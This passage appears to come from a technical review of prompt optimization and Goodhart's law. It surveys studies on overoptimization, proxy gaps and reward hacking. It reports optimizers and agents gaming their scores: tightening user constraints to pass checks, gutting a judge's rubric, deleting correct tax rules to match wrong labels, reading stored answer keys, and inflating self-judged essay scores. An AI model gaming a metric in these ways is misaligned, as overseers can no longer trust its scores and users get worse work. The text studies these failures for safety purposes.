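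Overfitting doesn't explain the training scores well, because an overfitted prompt should do much better on the training problems than on new ones. In the one run for which Singh gives training scores, the optimized prompt reached 40.0%, not far above its average test score. Oddly, the starting prompt scored 33.3% on the training problems and almost twice that on the test. The two sets may differ in difficulty, or the code may have scored them differently. The same table includes several scores of 41.7%, which Singh flags as impossible with 30 problems. On a set of logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts and the starting prompt both scored 79.2%.

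Whatever caused the loss, someone who measured only the training score would have seen a small improvement and adopted a prompt that did much worse on the test. The experiment also included a fixed prompt written for this kind of arithmetic, which scored 70.0% without optimization. A team should test an obvious alternative like that before it runs a search.

### Why the results differ

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tests three GPT-5.5 agents (a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert) on judging whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Each agent gives a verdict, and a fixed rule combines them. Ji optimized the agents' prompts in different orders. Whether the skeptic or the domain expert came first, the number of correct verdicts on 24 development examples rose from 15 to 16. On 120 held-out examples, the original prompts gave 64 correct verdicts, starting with the skeptic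 gave 71, and starting with the domain expert gave 61. Starting with the domain expert therefore probably made the prompts worse, despite the gain on the development examples.

| Study | Examples behind the first gain | Test examples | Gain on the first set (points) | Gain on the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, average of 17 runs | 14 to 32 | 30 to 66 | +7.9 | +5.2 |
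| Lumer and colleagues, first run | 24 | 500 | +20.2 | +7.9 |
| Singh, arithmetic with GEPA | 30 | 50 | +6.7 (one run) | −28.4 (five runs) |
| Ji, skeptic first | 24 | 120 | +4.2 | +5.8 |
| Ji, domain expert first | 24 | 120 | +4.2 | −2.5 |

(The figures for Lumer and colleagues are on a scale from 0 to 100.)

Much of the disagreement is to be expected with such small sets. Ji's development set had 24 examples, so one answer changed the score by 4.2 points, and the set could not have distinguished the two orders. Several test sets are also small. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the 3.3-point loss on competition maths was one problem out of 30.

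The studies also differ in what they measure. The gap between a prompt's score on the examples used to optimize it and its score on the test shows how much the first score overstates performance on new inputs. Comparing the optimized prompt with the starting prompt on the same test shows whether optimization helped. The deep-research prompt scored 9.3 points lower on the test than on validation but was still a clear improvement over its starting prompt. In Singh's experiment the gap seems to have been narrower, with 40.0% in training for one run against an average of 34.0% on the test, but the optimized prompts did far worse than the one they replaced.

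Whether a gain holds on new inputs probably also depends on what the optimizer had to learn. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the best prompt for instruction following had GPT-4.1 Mini list every constraint in a request and check its draft against them. That advice helps with almost any request, and accuracy rose by 23.8 points on the test, compared with 14.3 on validation. The hearsay prompt that gained 20 points on validation and 2 on the test contained a six-step legal procedure, which seems to have settled some borderline cases correctly and others wrongly. The refund team's policy is more like the hearsay rules than like advice to check a draft, so the team should expect to keep a smaller share of its gain.

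### Using a held-out set

How precisely a test set can measure a gain depends on its size. If the refund team reserves 80 of its 200 emails and the winning prompt passes 80% of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{80}} \approx 0.045$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 89%. That is enough to catch a disaster but not to confirm a gain of three points. Reserving more emails narrows the interval but leaves fewer for writing and choosing prompts, so a team with 200 emails can't do all three jobs well.

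The team can learn more by also running the old prompt on the same 80 emails and counting the changes. If the new prompt fixes ten replies and breaks none, luck is an unlikely explanation. If both prompts were equally good and each change were a coin toss, a result this one-sided in either direction would occur about once in 500 times. Seven fixes and six breaks, as in the hearsay example, are no evidence of improvement. The breaks are also worth reading individually, because one may involve a kind of customer the team must not fail.

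Similar emails should stay on the same side of the split. If the same faulty headphones produced 30 complaints and half of them are in the test set, a prompt with a special rule for those headphones will do well on the test but won't help with other emails. Lumer and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each topic within one set. Their winning prompt gained 0.112 on fresh questions about the training topics and 0.079 on new topics, which suggests that separating topics matters.

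Reusing a held-out set to choose between prompts makes it a less reliable test. If the team tests seven prompts on the reserved emails and keeps the best, the winner's curse applies again. Ji compared seven optimized versions with the original prompts on the 120 held-out examples. The best version's gain of 5.8 points looked statistically significant on its own (p = 0.016), but not after a correction for seven comparisons (p of about 0.11). Repeated runs of the original prompts also differed by about 3.3 points. Ji then tested the same version on another 120 examples and found a gain of 5.0 points, which is better evidence because the version had already been chosen. A team that optimizes its prompt every week would need a steady supply of new examples.

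Even a large, fresh and carefully separated test set can't show whether the metric measures what users want, because it uses the same metric as the search. Ji's panel could abstain when it was unsure, and the metric counted every abstention as an error. In the best version, the skeptic was instructed to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. On the first held-out set, this version corrected seven verdicts, all of them cases where the original panel had abstained. New examples can confirm that the panel now abstains less and scores higher, but not that its users wanted fewer abstentions.

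## When the score rises, is the task done better?

The gain from Ji's panel held on new examples, but it may only reflect how the metric treats abstentions. When a metric has this kind of error, further search can make the result worse, because the optimizer keeps the prompts that benefit from the error.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, according to how a measure stops tracking the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them, and the refund team could run into all four.

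In regressional Goodhart, the measure is only partly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest one available is probably not the best. Suppose a judge's rating of each refund prompt is the prompt's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true gain is then a fixed share of the measured gain:

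$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the variance of quality is three times that of the error, a prompt that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 3 points better. The gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score, but a higher score still means better replies. The winner's curse is the same effect when the error comes from testing on few emails.

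Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces outputs unlike those on which the measure worked. The team's past replies may have run from 60 to 200 words, and the shorter ones may well have been clearer. The reply "Clause 4.2 applies to your order" has only six words, far below that range, and is unhelpful.

In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal, but raising the measure doesn't cause the goal to be met. Staff who cited a clause number had usually looked up the policy, so a citation in an old email is a good sign that the decision was correct. But telling the model to cite a clause makes it write a number without making it check the policy.

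In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal games the measure. If the team paid an outside contractor by pass rate, the contractor could supply a prompt that makes the model list every clause in every reply. An optimizer might find the same prompt without anyone trying to cheat, so the trick alone doesn't show which variant of Goodhart produced it.

### How true quality can rise and then fall

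The classic measurements come from reward models, which are language models trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs to give higher scores to outputs people would prefer. Because asking people to grade every stage of an optimization run is expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, and then optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n selection. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

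They plotted the gold score against how far the outputs had moved from where they started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a policy π gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x) for input x, and π₀ is the starting policy, the distance is

$$d(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when nothing has changed and, like the improbability of a prompt, comes in nats. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score followed

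$$\alpha\sqrt{d} - \beta d$$

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The gain peaks at √d = α/2β and then shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates per input, and it also predicted the results with up to 60,000.

An error that is independent of quality and normally distributed can't produce such a peak, because the true score would keep rising with the measured one. Gao and colleagues concluded that their proxies' errors had a different distribution or that another variant of Goodhart's law applied. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the error's distribution can be enough to make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the highest scores. This happens when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

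Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimizing against a proxy trained on a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With N comparisons, the achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log N,\; d)}$$

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log N, so it supports only about twice the distance. Optimizing beyond that distance brings no further gain and may do damage.

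Neither experiment involved prompts. In both, the proxies also learned from labels that reflected the true score, so more labels made them more accurate. Running the refund team's script on more emails, however, would not make it measure politeness.

### The gap between the score and the intent

Call the metric's score for an output the proxy reward, R̂, and call the score that a perfect measure of the intent would give the true reward, R. If both use the same scale, the proxy gap is the difference between their averages under a policy:

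$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{R}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

This is the definition in Wahi's framework paper of September 2026, a single-author preprint with mathematics and a small numerical example but no new experiments on language models. (Wang and colleagues define the gap with the opposite sign.) A positive gap means that the score overstates quality. The gap can grow even when quality improves. If the score rises by 0.3 and true quality by 0.1, the gap grows by 0.2.

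A scoring error that is the same for every prompt adds to the gap between score and quality, but it is harmless because it doesn't change which prompt ranks first. Errors on outputs that no candidate prompt produces are also harmless. For example, if a judge gave full marks to any reply in Latin, it wouldn't affect the result unless the optimizer tried a prompt that led to Latin.

An error does harm when it changes the order of outputs that the search can reach. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models this by splitting the reward into true quality q and a spurious feature s. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on distance ideally multiplies the starting probability of each output by

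$$\exp\big(k\,[\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s]\big)$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here α is the weight on true quality, and k is the strength of the optimization. Suppose the task model produces two kinds of refund reply equally often. One is correct but plain (q = 1, s = 0), and the other is polished but wrong (q = 0, s = 1). If α is 0.4, their rewards are 0.4 and 0.6. With k = 1, the wrong reply's share rises from 50% to 55%. With k = 20, it rises to 98%. The metric is equally faulty in both cases, but stronger optimization makes the fault matter more. If s were the same for both replies, it would cancel out when the probabilities are rescaled, which is why a constant error has no effect.

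### Limiting how far the outputs move

If the outputs barely change, the gap can't change much either. Let M now stand for the width of the range in which the error R̂ − R can lie. Wahi gives the bound

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d(\pi,\pi_0)}{2}}$$

The proof takes two steps:

1. The average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs.
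2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance is at most √(d/2).

If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so M is 2. A prompt that moves the outputs by 0.02 nats can change the gap by at most 0.2. At 2 nats the bound reaches 2, the full width of the error's range, so it doesn't rule out any possible change in the gap. Even a small bound doesn't guarantee that the replies have improved, because it applies only to the gap.

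To apply the bound, a team has to limit d itself. Best-of-n selection does this automatically, because its distance is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 1.2 nats for eight candidates. Prompt optimization has no comparable formula. A limit on the number of words or edits restricts only the text, not its effect on the outputs. Suppose the refund model answers with a bare clause number 1% of the time, and one added line, "Give only the clause number", raises this to 90%. The distance is then at least

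$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.8$$

nats, and the bound is useless. Edit limits have loopholes as well. A single edit can replace a whole page, and many small edits can add up to a new prompt. Measuring d directly is often impractical, because hosted models may not reveal the probabilities of their outputs.

Moving farther does not always widen the gap either. Wahi shows this with three worthless outputs, each with a true reward of 0. The metric wrongly gives the middle one a 1.

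| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | Distance from the start | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Far | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Near | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The far policy moves about 20 times as far as the near one, but it moves away from the output with the error, so its gap shrinks. If each method may also keep the starting policy, the largest possible gap is 0.333 for the far method and 0.400 for the near one. The distance a policy moves limits how much damage is possible, but the direction determines whether the gap grows.

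### Five outputs and two faulty metrics

Wahi uses a model that can produce only five outputs to illustrate what happens to true quality. The numbers in the table are Wahi's, but the descriptions are invented to fit the refund example.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: friendly but settles nothing | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b: answers half the request | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
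| c: full and correct | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d: right clause, hardly explained | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e: clause number alone | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward before optimization is 0.3085. Proxy A overrates two initially rare outputs, like the refund team's script. Proxy B overrates the most common output, as a judge scoring courtesy might.

Wahi compares three ways of optimizing against each proxy:

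- **Selection** draws up to 4,096 outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.
- **Flexible optimization** multiplies each probability by exp(kR̂) and rescales, with k up to 20. It can shift probability between any outputs and stands in for training the weights.
- **Bounded conditioning** stands in for prompting. It multiplies the five probabilities by exp(tf), where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs a to e, and rescales. The optimizer can choose only t, between −2 and 2, so it can push towards e or towards a but can't pick out an output in the middle.

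These are the resulting true rewards:

| Method | Proxy A: highest on the way | Proxy A: at the end | Proxy B: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Flexible optimization | 0.666 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Bounded conditioning | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.042 |

(Wahi's formulas also yield the values that the preprint doesn't print, which are the 0.607 and the final results of selection and flexible optimization under proxy B.)

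Under proxy A, a moderate amount of optimization more than doubles the true reward. Selection does best with eight candidates, which usually include a full and correct reply but rarely a bare clause number. With 100 candidates, the true reward is 0.290, already below its starting value. The proxy reward doesn't reveal this decline, since it rises from 0.776 with eight candidates to 0.933 with 64. Bounded conditioning looks safest here only because its budget stops it before the true reward falls too far. If t could go up to 5, its true reward would fall to 0.293.

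Under proxy B, every method makes the outputs worse from the beginning. Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates cuts the true reward from 0.309 to 0.179. Bounded conditioning ends at 0.042, below the 0.095 of flexible optimization, although it is more restricted. The overrated output is common at the start, so a little optimization is enough to make it dominate. Wahi chose the end points for illustration, so the ranking of the methods means little, and real prompts don't change probabilities according to such a simple formula. But the example proves that restricting a method doesn't necessarily protect quality.

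The two proxies differ from the first step. Under flexible optimization, the true reward changes with k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathrm{Cov}(R, \hat{R})$$

The covariance is positive if, among the model's current outputs, those with higher scores tend to be better. At the start it is about 0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B. Optimization under proxy A makes d and e more common, and the true reward peaks when the covariance reaches zero. Checking the metric on ordinary replies could therefore reveal the problem with proxy B, but proxy A would pass.

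*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same zero-covariance condition for a softer version of best-of-n that favours high scores without always taking the highest. It also proves that, under some assumptions, the true reward in ordinary best-of-n can switch between rising and falling at most once as n grows. A constant error gives a steady rise, proxy A a rise and then a fall, and proxy B a steady fall. Prompt search has no such guarantee, because a new prompt can change many outputs at once rather than gradually.

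### Is prompt search safer because it is weaker?

A prompt optimizer can't change the task model's weights, so it seems to have fewer ways to exploit a metric than reinforcement learning. Wahi proves a limited version of this claim. If every policy one method can reach is also available to a second, the first method's largest possible gap can't exceed the second's, because adding options can't lower a maximum.

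The result is weaker than it looks because it depends on training being able to reproduce everything a prompt can make a model do, which nobody has shown for a given model, method and budget. Even where training can do this, the result compares the worst available policies, which an optimizer may never find. Prompt optimizers such as GEPA can also search very efficiently. Written feedback on why a reply lost points can lead them to a shortcut that reinforcement learning would have to produce by chance before it could reinforce it.

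Moving farther from the starting model doesn't always produce worse results. In the reward-model experiments, reinforcement learning moved much farther than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, yet its gold score peaked higher. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. They also found that a larger task model gained less from optimization than a smaller one but overoptimized by about the same amount.

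Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of search methods in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated environments with written rules and a scoring system, and had a model propose strategies that would score well. For 32 of the environments, they took real regulations in which the authorities had closed loopholes, and removed the corrections. The other 40 contained planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds. They did not tell the model to look for loopholes. The table gives recall, the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of rollouts.

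| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

On the real regulations, reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, and 90.85% of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 78.73% for EvoPrompt. It had no advantage on the planted loopholes. When trained on the real regulations instead, it did better on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points at the best stage of training, though choosing that stage afterwards makes the gain look larger. Reinforcement learning was often better at finding loopholes, but the weaker methods still found between two fifths and three fifths of them.

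These figures are less relevant to prompt optimization than the name EvoPrompt suggests. All the methods searched for strategies for one environment at a time, and none produced a prompt for reuse on new inputs. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an optimized prompt would contain an exploit. Its most striking figure, a 25-fold difference between the top scores of reinforcement learning and iterative prompting, comes from a single environment about social-media engagement. Wahi warns against treating it as a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning exploits a metric.

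Liu and colleagues also tried to restrain reinforcement learning by penalizing KL divergence. In three environments, average recall was 0.70 without the penalty and between 0.67 and 0.73 with it, depending on its strength. Such small differences could easily be noise. The loopholes may have been close to what the model would have written anyway, in which case the penalty would do little to stop the model from using them.

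### What decides the outcome

The evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking of prompt search, selection and reinforcement learning by safety. Safety depends most on whether the metric correctly ranks the outputs a method can produce, especially the highest-scoring ones. For the refund team, those outputs depend on its candidate prompts. A prompt that asks for brevity can lead the model to write six-word replies, even if the team saw none while checking its metric.

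The effect of optimization also depends on how common the overrated outputs are at the start. If they are common, as under proxy B, even light optimization does damage. If they are rare, a short search may bring real improvement, though a long one may undo it. The team can't tell from the metric's score when further search starts to do harm, so it needs separate evidence of quality, such as staff grades on a sample of replies from each new prompt.

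Combining methods can make a small fault much larger. Suppose bare clause numbers make up 1% of the refund model's replies, and the script scores them above all other replies. If the team draws eight replies to each email and sends the highest-scoring one, about 8% of customers get a bare number. If a new prompt raises the share of bare numbers to 20%, the same selection step sends them to 83% of customers. The team would miss most of this damage by testing the prompt alone, so it has to check the replies it would actually send.

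## What have prompt optimizers been seen to do to raise a score?

Much of the evidence on overoptimization comes from reward models, invented examples and environments that researchers built to be exploitable. There are now also reports from ordinary tasks, where nobody deliberately built a loophole into the metric. In these cases, the problem started with the wording of a constraint, the harness (the code that runs the model and computes the score), the labels, or the judge.

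### Tightening the user's constraints

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, describe an optimizer that can work without labels or a scoring function. The user supplies a starting prompt and a list of criteria in plain language, and PrefPO does the following:

1. If there is only one starting prompt, a language model writes a variant of it, so that the pool contains two.
2. PrefPO picks two prompts from the pool at random and runs the task model under each.
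3. A model called the discriminator compares the outputs against the criteria, chooses the better one and explains what the other lacks. It doesn't receive the prompts, so a prompt gets no credit for what it promises.
4. An optimizer model rewrites the losing prompt to address the explanation, and the new version joins the pool.
5. After 15 rounds of steps 2 to 4, PrefPO selects a prompt from the pool.

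PrefPO's pairwise comparisons come from reward model training, on the reasoning that it is easier to say which of two outputs is better than to score either one reliably. On nine reasoning tasks with labelled examples, PrefPO's average accuracy was 87.5%, about the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%).

The unwanted behaviour appeared mostly on a different test, IFEval-Hard. Singhal and his co-authors built it from IFEval, a set of 541 requests whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit, a banned letter or a fixed closing phrase. They kept the 148 requests on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. On this test, the optimizer rewrites one user's request at a time instead of writing an instruction for many inputs. GEPA and MIPROv2 aren't designed for that, so TextGrad was the only competitor.

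Some of the rewritten requests were stricter than the originals. A request for "at least 50" sentences became "exactly 65", and a limit of 300 words became 200. Other rewrites banned words that the user had not mentioned. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, which they define as adding restrictions beyond the criteria to make outputs more likely to pass. They had GPT-4.1 check each prompt for it three times and took the majority verdict.

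| Prompts | Passed all 20 runs (%) | Length compared with the original | Flagged as hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 0, by selection | 1 | 12.8 |
| TextGrad | 84.5 | 14.7 times | 85.8 |
| PrefPO | 82.4 | 4.7 times | 37.2 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7 | 2.2 times | 31 |

PrefPO-Minimal is the same method with an added instruction to change the prompt as little as possible.

TextGrad's prompts can become very restrictive. One user wanted a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with the line "Is there anything else I can help with?". TextGrad's 4,002-character prompt bans quotation marks, apostrophes, contractions, accented letters and titles throughout the poem, and includes a long checklist for verifying the last line. PrefPO's prompt for the same task has 350 characters, and both prompts passed every time.

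Such long prompts are also hard to maintain. Singhal and colleagues rated prompts from 0 to 6 on what they call prompt hygiene, which combines readability, specification quality and ease of maintenance. An LLM judge gave the original requests 5.50 on average, PrefPO's prompts 5.16 and TextGrad's 2.76. On a sample of ten requests, 16 of the company's researchers and engineers also preferred PrefPO's prompts, by 3.53 to 2.60, but they often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.17, where 1 is perfect.

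### A trick or a sensible margin?

There is a good case for the stricter limits, because language models are poor at counting their own words and will often break a limit that the prompt repeats exactly. Suppose a model asked for fewer than 300 words writes 280 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. About 9% of its replies are too long, and the chance that 20 in a row all pass is only 15%. If the prompt asks for fewer than 280 words and the average falls to 260, that chance rises to 93%. A careful human writer would leave a similar margin. The higher score reflects a real improvement, because the user wanted a reply under 300 words and now gets it more reliably.

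The argument doesn't justify a limit of 200. In this invented example, a margin of 20 words prevents nearly all the failures. Cutting another 80 would gain at most seven points and take away more than a quarter of the space for content. The metric doesn't discourage the larger cut, because IFEval checks only whether the reply meets the formal requirements. A 190-word reply that leaves out half of what the user needed passes as easily as a complete 290-word reply.

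These prompts also don't fit the usual definition of reward hacking very well, because the word count is correct and the prompt does make the model obey it. The optimizer exploits the fact that the metric measures nothing else. The refund script has the same gap, since it gives full marks to a bare clause number. This does harm only if the replies get worse. Singhal and colleagues maintain that they do, but they measured the restrictions in the prompts, not the quality of the replies.

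*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) measures more clearly how optimization can narrow a model's behaviour. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, at tic-tac-toe. In 200 games against a simple rule-based opponent, the original model played 96 different sequences of moves, and the model with GEPA's prompt played six. The lost variety doesn't matter to someone who only wants to win, but it makes the model a much less interesting opponent, and the Elo rating doesn't measure that. In the same way, the refund team's customers could begin to receive nearly identical replies without the team's score showing it.

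### What one judge's flags can show

The hacking rates depend on how GPT-4.1 interpreted a strict rule. Its instructions define any hard limit tighter than the criteria as a hack. In one of their worked examples, a prompt fails because it asks for at most 150 words when the criterion is fewer than 200. A target of 950 to 1,100 words, where the criterion is at least 900, is acceptable because the prompt presents it as a suggestion. In another example, a prompt fails because it tells the model not to use the required closing phrase anywhere else, although most users would probably want the phrase only once. The 20-word margin in the calculation above would also count as a hack. The 86% figure therefore means that most of TextGrad's prompts tightened something, and some of those changes were surely reasonable. GPT-4.1 also ignores restrictions on content, so it could miss a prompt that narrows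 the topic to make a format easier.

GPT-4.1, the judge, also flagged one in eight of the untouched requests, including one for startup ideas that asked for the answer in English. It treated English as an extra restriction because the listed criteria didn't mention it, even though the user had asked for it. Comparing a prompt with a list of criteria is unreliable in such cases because the list can leave out part of what the user wanted.

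No person checked the hacking labels. GPT-4.1 voted three times on each prompt, and its votes were unanimous for 83% to 91% of the prompts, depending on the method, but it could have made the same mistake all three times. Singhal and colleagues were also comparing their own method, PrefPO, with a rival, TextGrad. The 49-point gap between the two is too large to be chance, but prompt length may explain part of it, because the judge had to check every line for restrictions and TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's.

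Singhal and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap but didn't test it. TextGrad keeps revising one prompt, so restrictions can accumulate, while PrefPO spreads its edits over a pool of prompts. PrefPO-Minimal had the fewest flags and the lowest pass rate, which is consistent with the idea that added restrictions help a prompt pass.

### An optimizer at work on contracts and code

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a wider range of failures from several months of running prompt optimization in production, mostly for checking contracts. The main loop divides the work among several model roles. A critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, an optimizer drafts a small edit, and a reviewer approves or rejects the edit's text. A coordinating agent then applies an approved edit, reruns the evaluation and keeps the new prompt if the pass rate on the training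 cases hasn't fallen. A second, simpler loop rewrites an LLM judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to reference scores. Many of the failures occurred before Wahi had added all of the system's safeguards.

The loops ran on ten evaluation suites. Nine covered legal and commercial documents, with tasks such as finding clauses that break company policy, and the tenth covered code quality in 54 repositories. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and the largest had 100. In the policy suites, each case had a reviewer's verdict on a clause, the passage they had marked and their explanation. The system scored all three separately.

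Wahi is the report's only author and also wrote the framework paper with the five-output example, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. The pass rates come from single runs on one family of models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments because the system is private. The report is good evidence that these failures can happen, since each is a specific incident with a plausible mechanism, but it can't show how often they happen.

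### Faults in the harness

In an early version of the loop for code quality, a judge rated each repository's qualities from 1 to 5, and the optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce the average difference from the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge returned prose with no ratings, so the harness silently entered a 3 for every quality.

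The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the gutted prompt. A constant 3 can have a lower average error than a real judge because a score in the middle of the scale is never very far from the reference score. Suppose the reference scores for three repositories are 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives 4, 5 and 4. The judge's average error is 1.33, while a row of 3s has an error of 0.67. The metric didn't penalize the row of 3s for failing to show which repository is better.

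Wahi's account is inconsistent about how the fault was found, though in both versions the score did not reveal it. In the text, the automatic selection step promoted the prompt and a person caught it afterwards, but a table of the safeguards' interventions lists the same incident among the automatic rejections.

Harness faults can also eliminate good prompts. One edit asked the agent to return a list of findings instead of a single structured object. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the new format, which could give a good prompt a pass rate of 0%. In another case, the script compared the agent's quotation with the passage the reviewer had marked. It divided the number of words they shared by the number that appeared in either, and required a score of at least 0.5. If a reviewer marks a 100-word clause and the agent quotes only the 40 words that matter, the answer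 scores 0.4 and fails. An optimizer using this metric would tend to favour prompts that make the agent quote more boilerplate.

*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, a study with a preregistered main analysis, shows how easily a harness fault can look like an optimizer trading an unmeasured requirement for a measured one. The study tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on tasks where the prompt stated requirements that the metric left out, such as valid citations. The optimizers appeared to make this trade on HotpotQA, where the share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points and citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points.

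A later analysis of the same outputs gave a different explanation. The optimized prompts led the model to reason before it produced the required structured answer, and the harness limited every response to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Between 13.9% and 47.0% of the responses ended before any answer appeared. Among responses that a program could still read, the net loss was within 3 points of zero. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, no answers were cut off, the loss in content stayed below 1 point, and accuracy rose further. The optimizers had not led the model to neglect its citations, but the optimized prompts had still broken an explicit instruction about format, which the lenient metric didn't show.

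Learning the harness's conventions can even be useful. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 competition maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of that 5.6-point gain came from learning how the answer key was written, not from better mathematics. For example, the key used exact values instead of decimals, so the model may have known the mathematics already and lost marks for writing 0.33 instead of 1/3. Learning to give exact values makes the model more useful if the people who use its answers need them, but otherwise it only raises the score.

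The rhyme instruction that APE found in 2022 also belongs with these cases, since it won through a quirk of the scoring code.

### Wrong labels

The optimizer in Wahi's report did its most direct damage because of a wrong label. A program turned reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a certain piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer had described a violation. One mislabelled agreement lacked tax clauses that the law in its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge relied on the label and marked the finding as a false alarm.

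The optimizer treated the false alarm as a fault in the prompt and deleted the rules on tax compliance. This improved agreement with the labels but made the agent worse at its job. The optimizer used no trick, and even a perfect judge would have given the same verdict from the same label. Held-out cases processed by the same faulty program would not have helped either.

Melcer and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear loss from deliberately wrong answers, perhaps because their optimizer started from simple prompts. Wahi's prompt already contained specific rules, and an optimizer can remove a rule much more easily than it can teach a model to solve a puzzle wrongly. The refund team's situation is closer to Wahi's. If the company renumbered its clauses and some of the 200 emails kept the old numbers, an optimizer could delete a correct rule to match those emails. But Wahi's case is a single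 incident, and none of the other studies here documents a similar deletion.

Labels can also leak to agents. In six of Wahi's suites, agents that gained access to stored answer keys scored 100%, while agents without access scored 35.3% to 88.9%.

### Learning what the judge likes

Two research groups described the basic problem with LLM judges in 2024, before most of today's optimizers existed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, a judge scored the current version from 1 to 10 and gave written advice, and an author model rewrote the essay to follow the advice. The same model played both roles, with the same rubric. Three human annotators then scored each essay without seeing the earlier versions.

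With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, which depend least on taste. The researchers also had a copy of the judge score each essay without seeing the conversation that produced it, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. When the author and the judge could read different amounts of the earlier conversation, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The shared history therefore seems to have mattered more than the use of an LLM itself. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and its essays improved towards the end.

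Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, because no weights change. They also describe work from the same year by Alexander Pan (a different Pan) and colleagues, in which a model revised tweets to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic, according to simulated readers. Toxicity wasn't part of the objective, so the increase was a side effect, whereas the essay judge gave inaccurate scores for the quality it was meant to measure.

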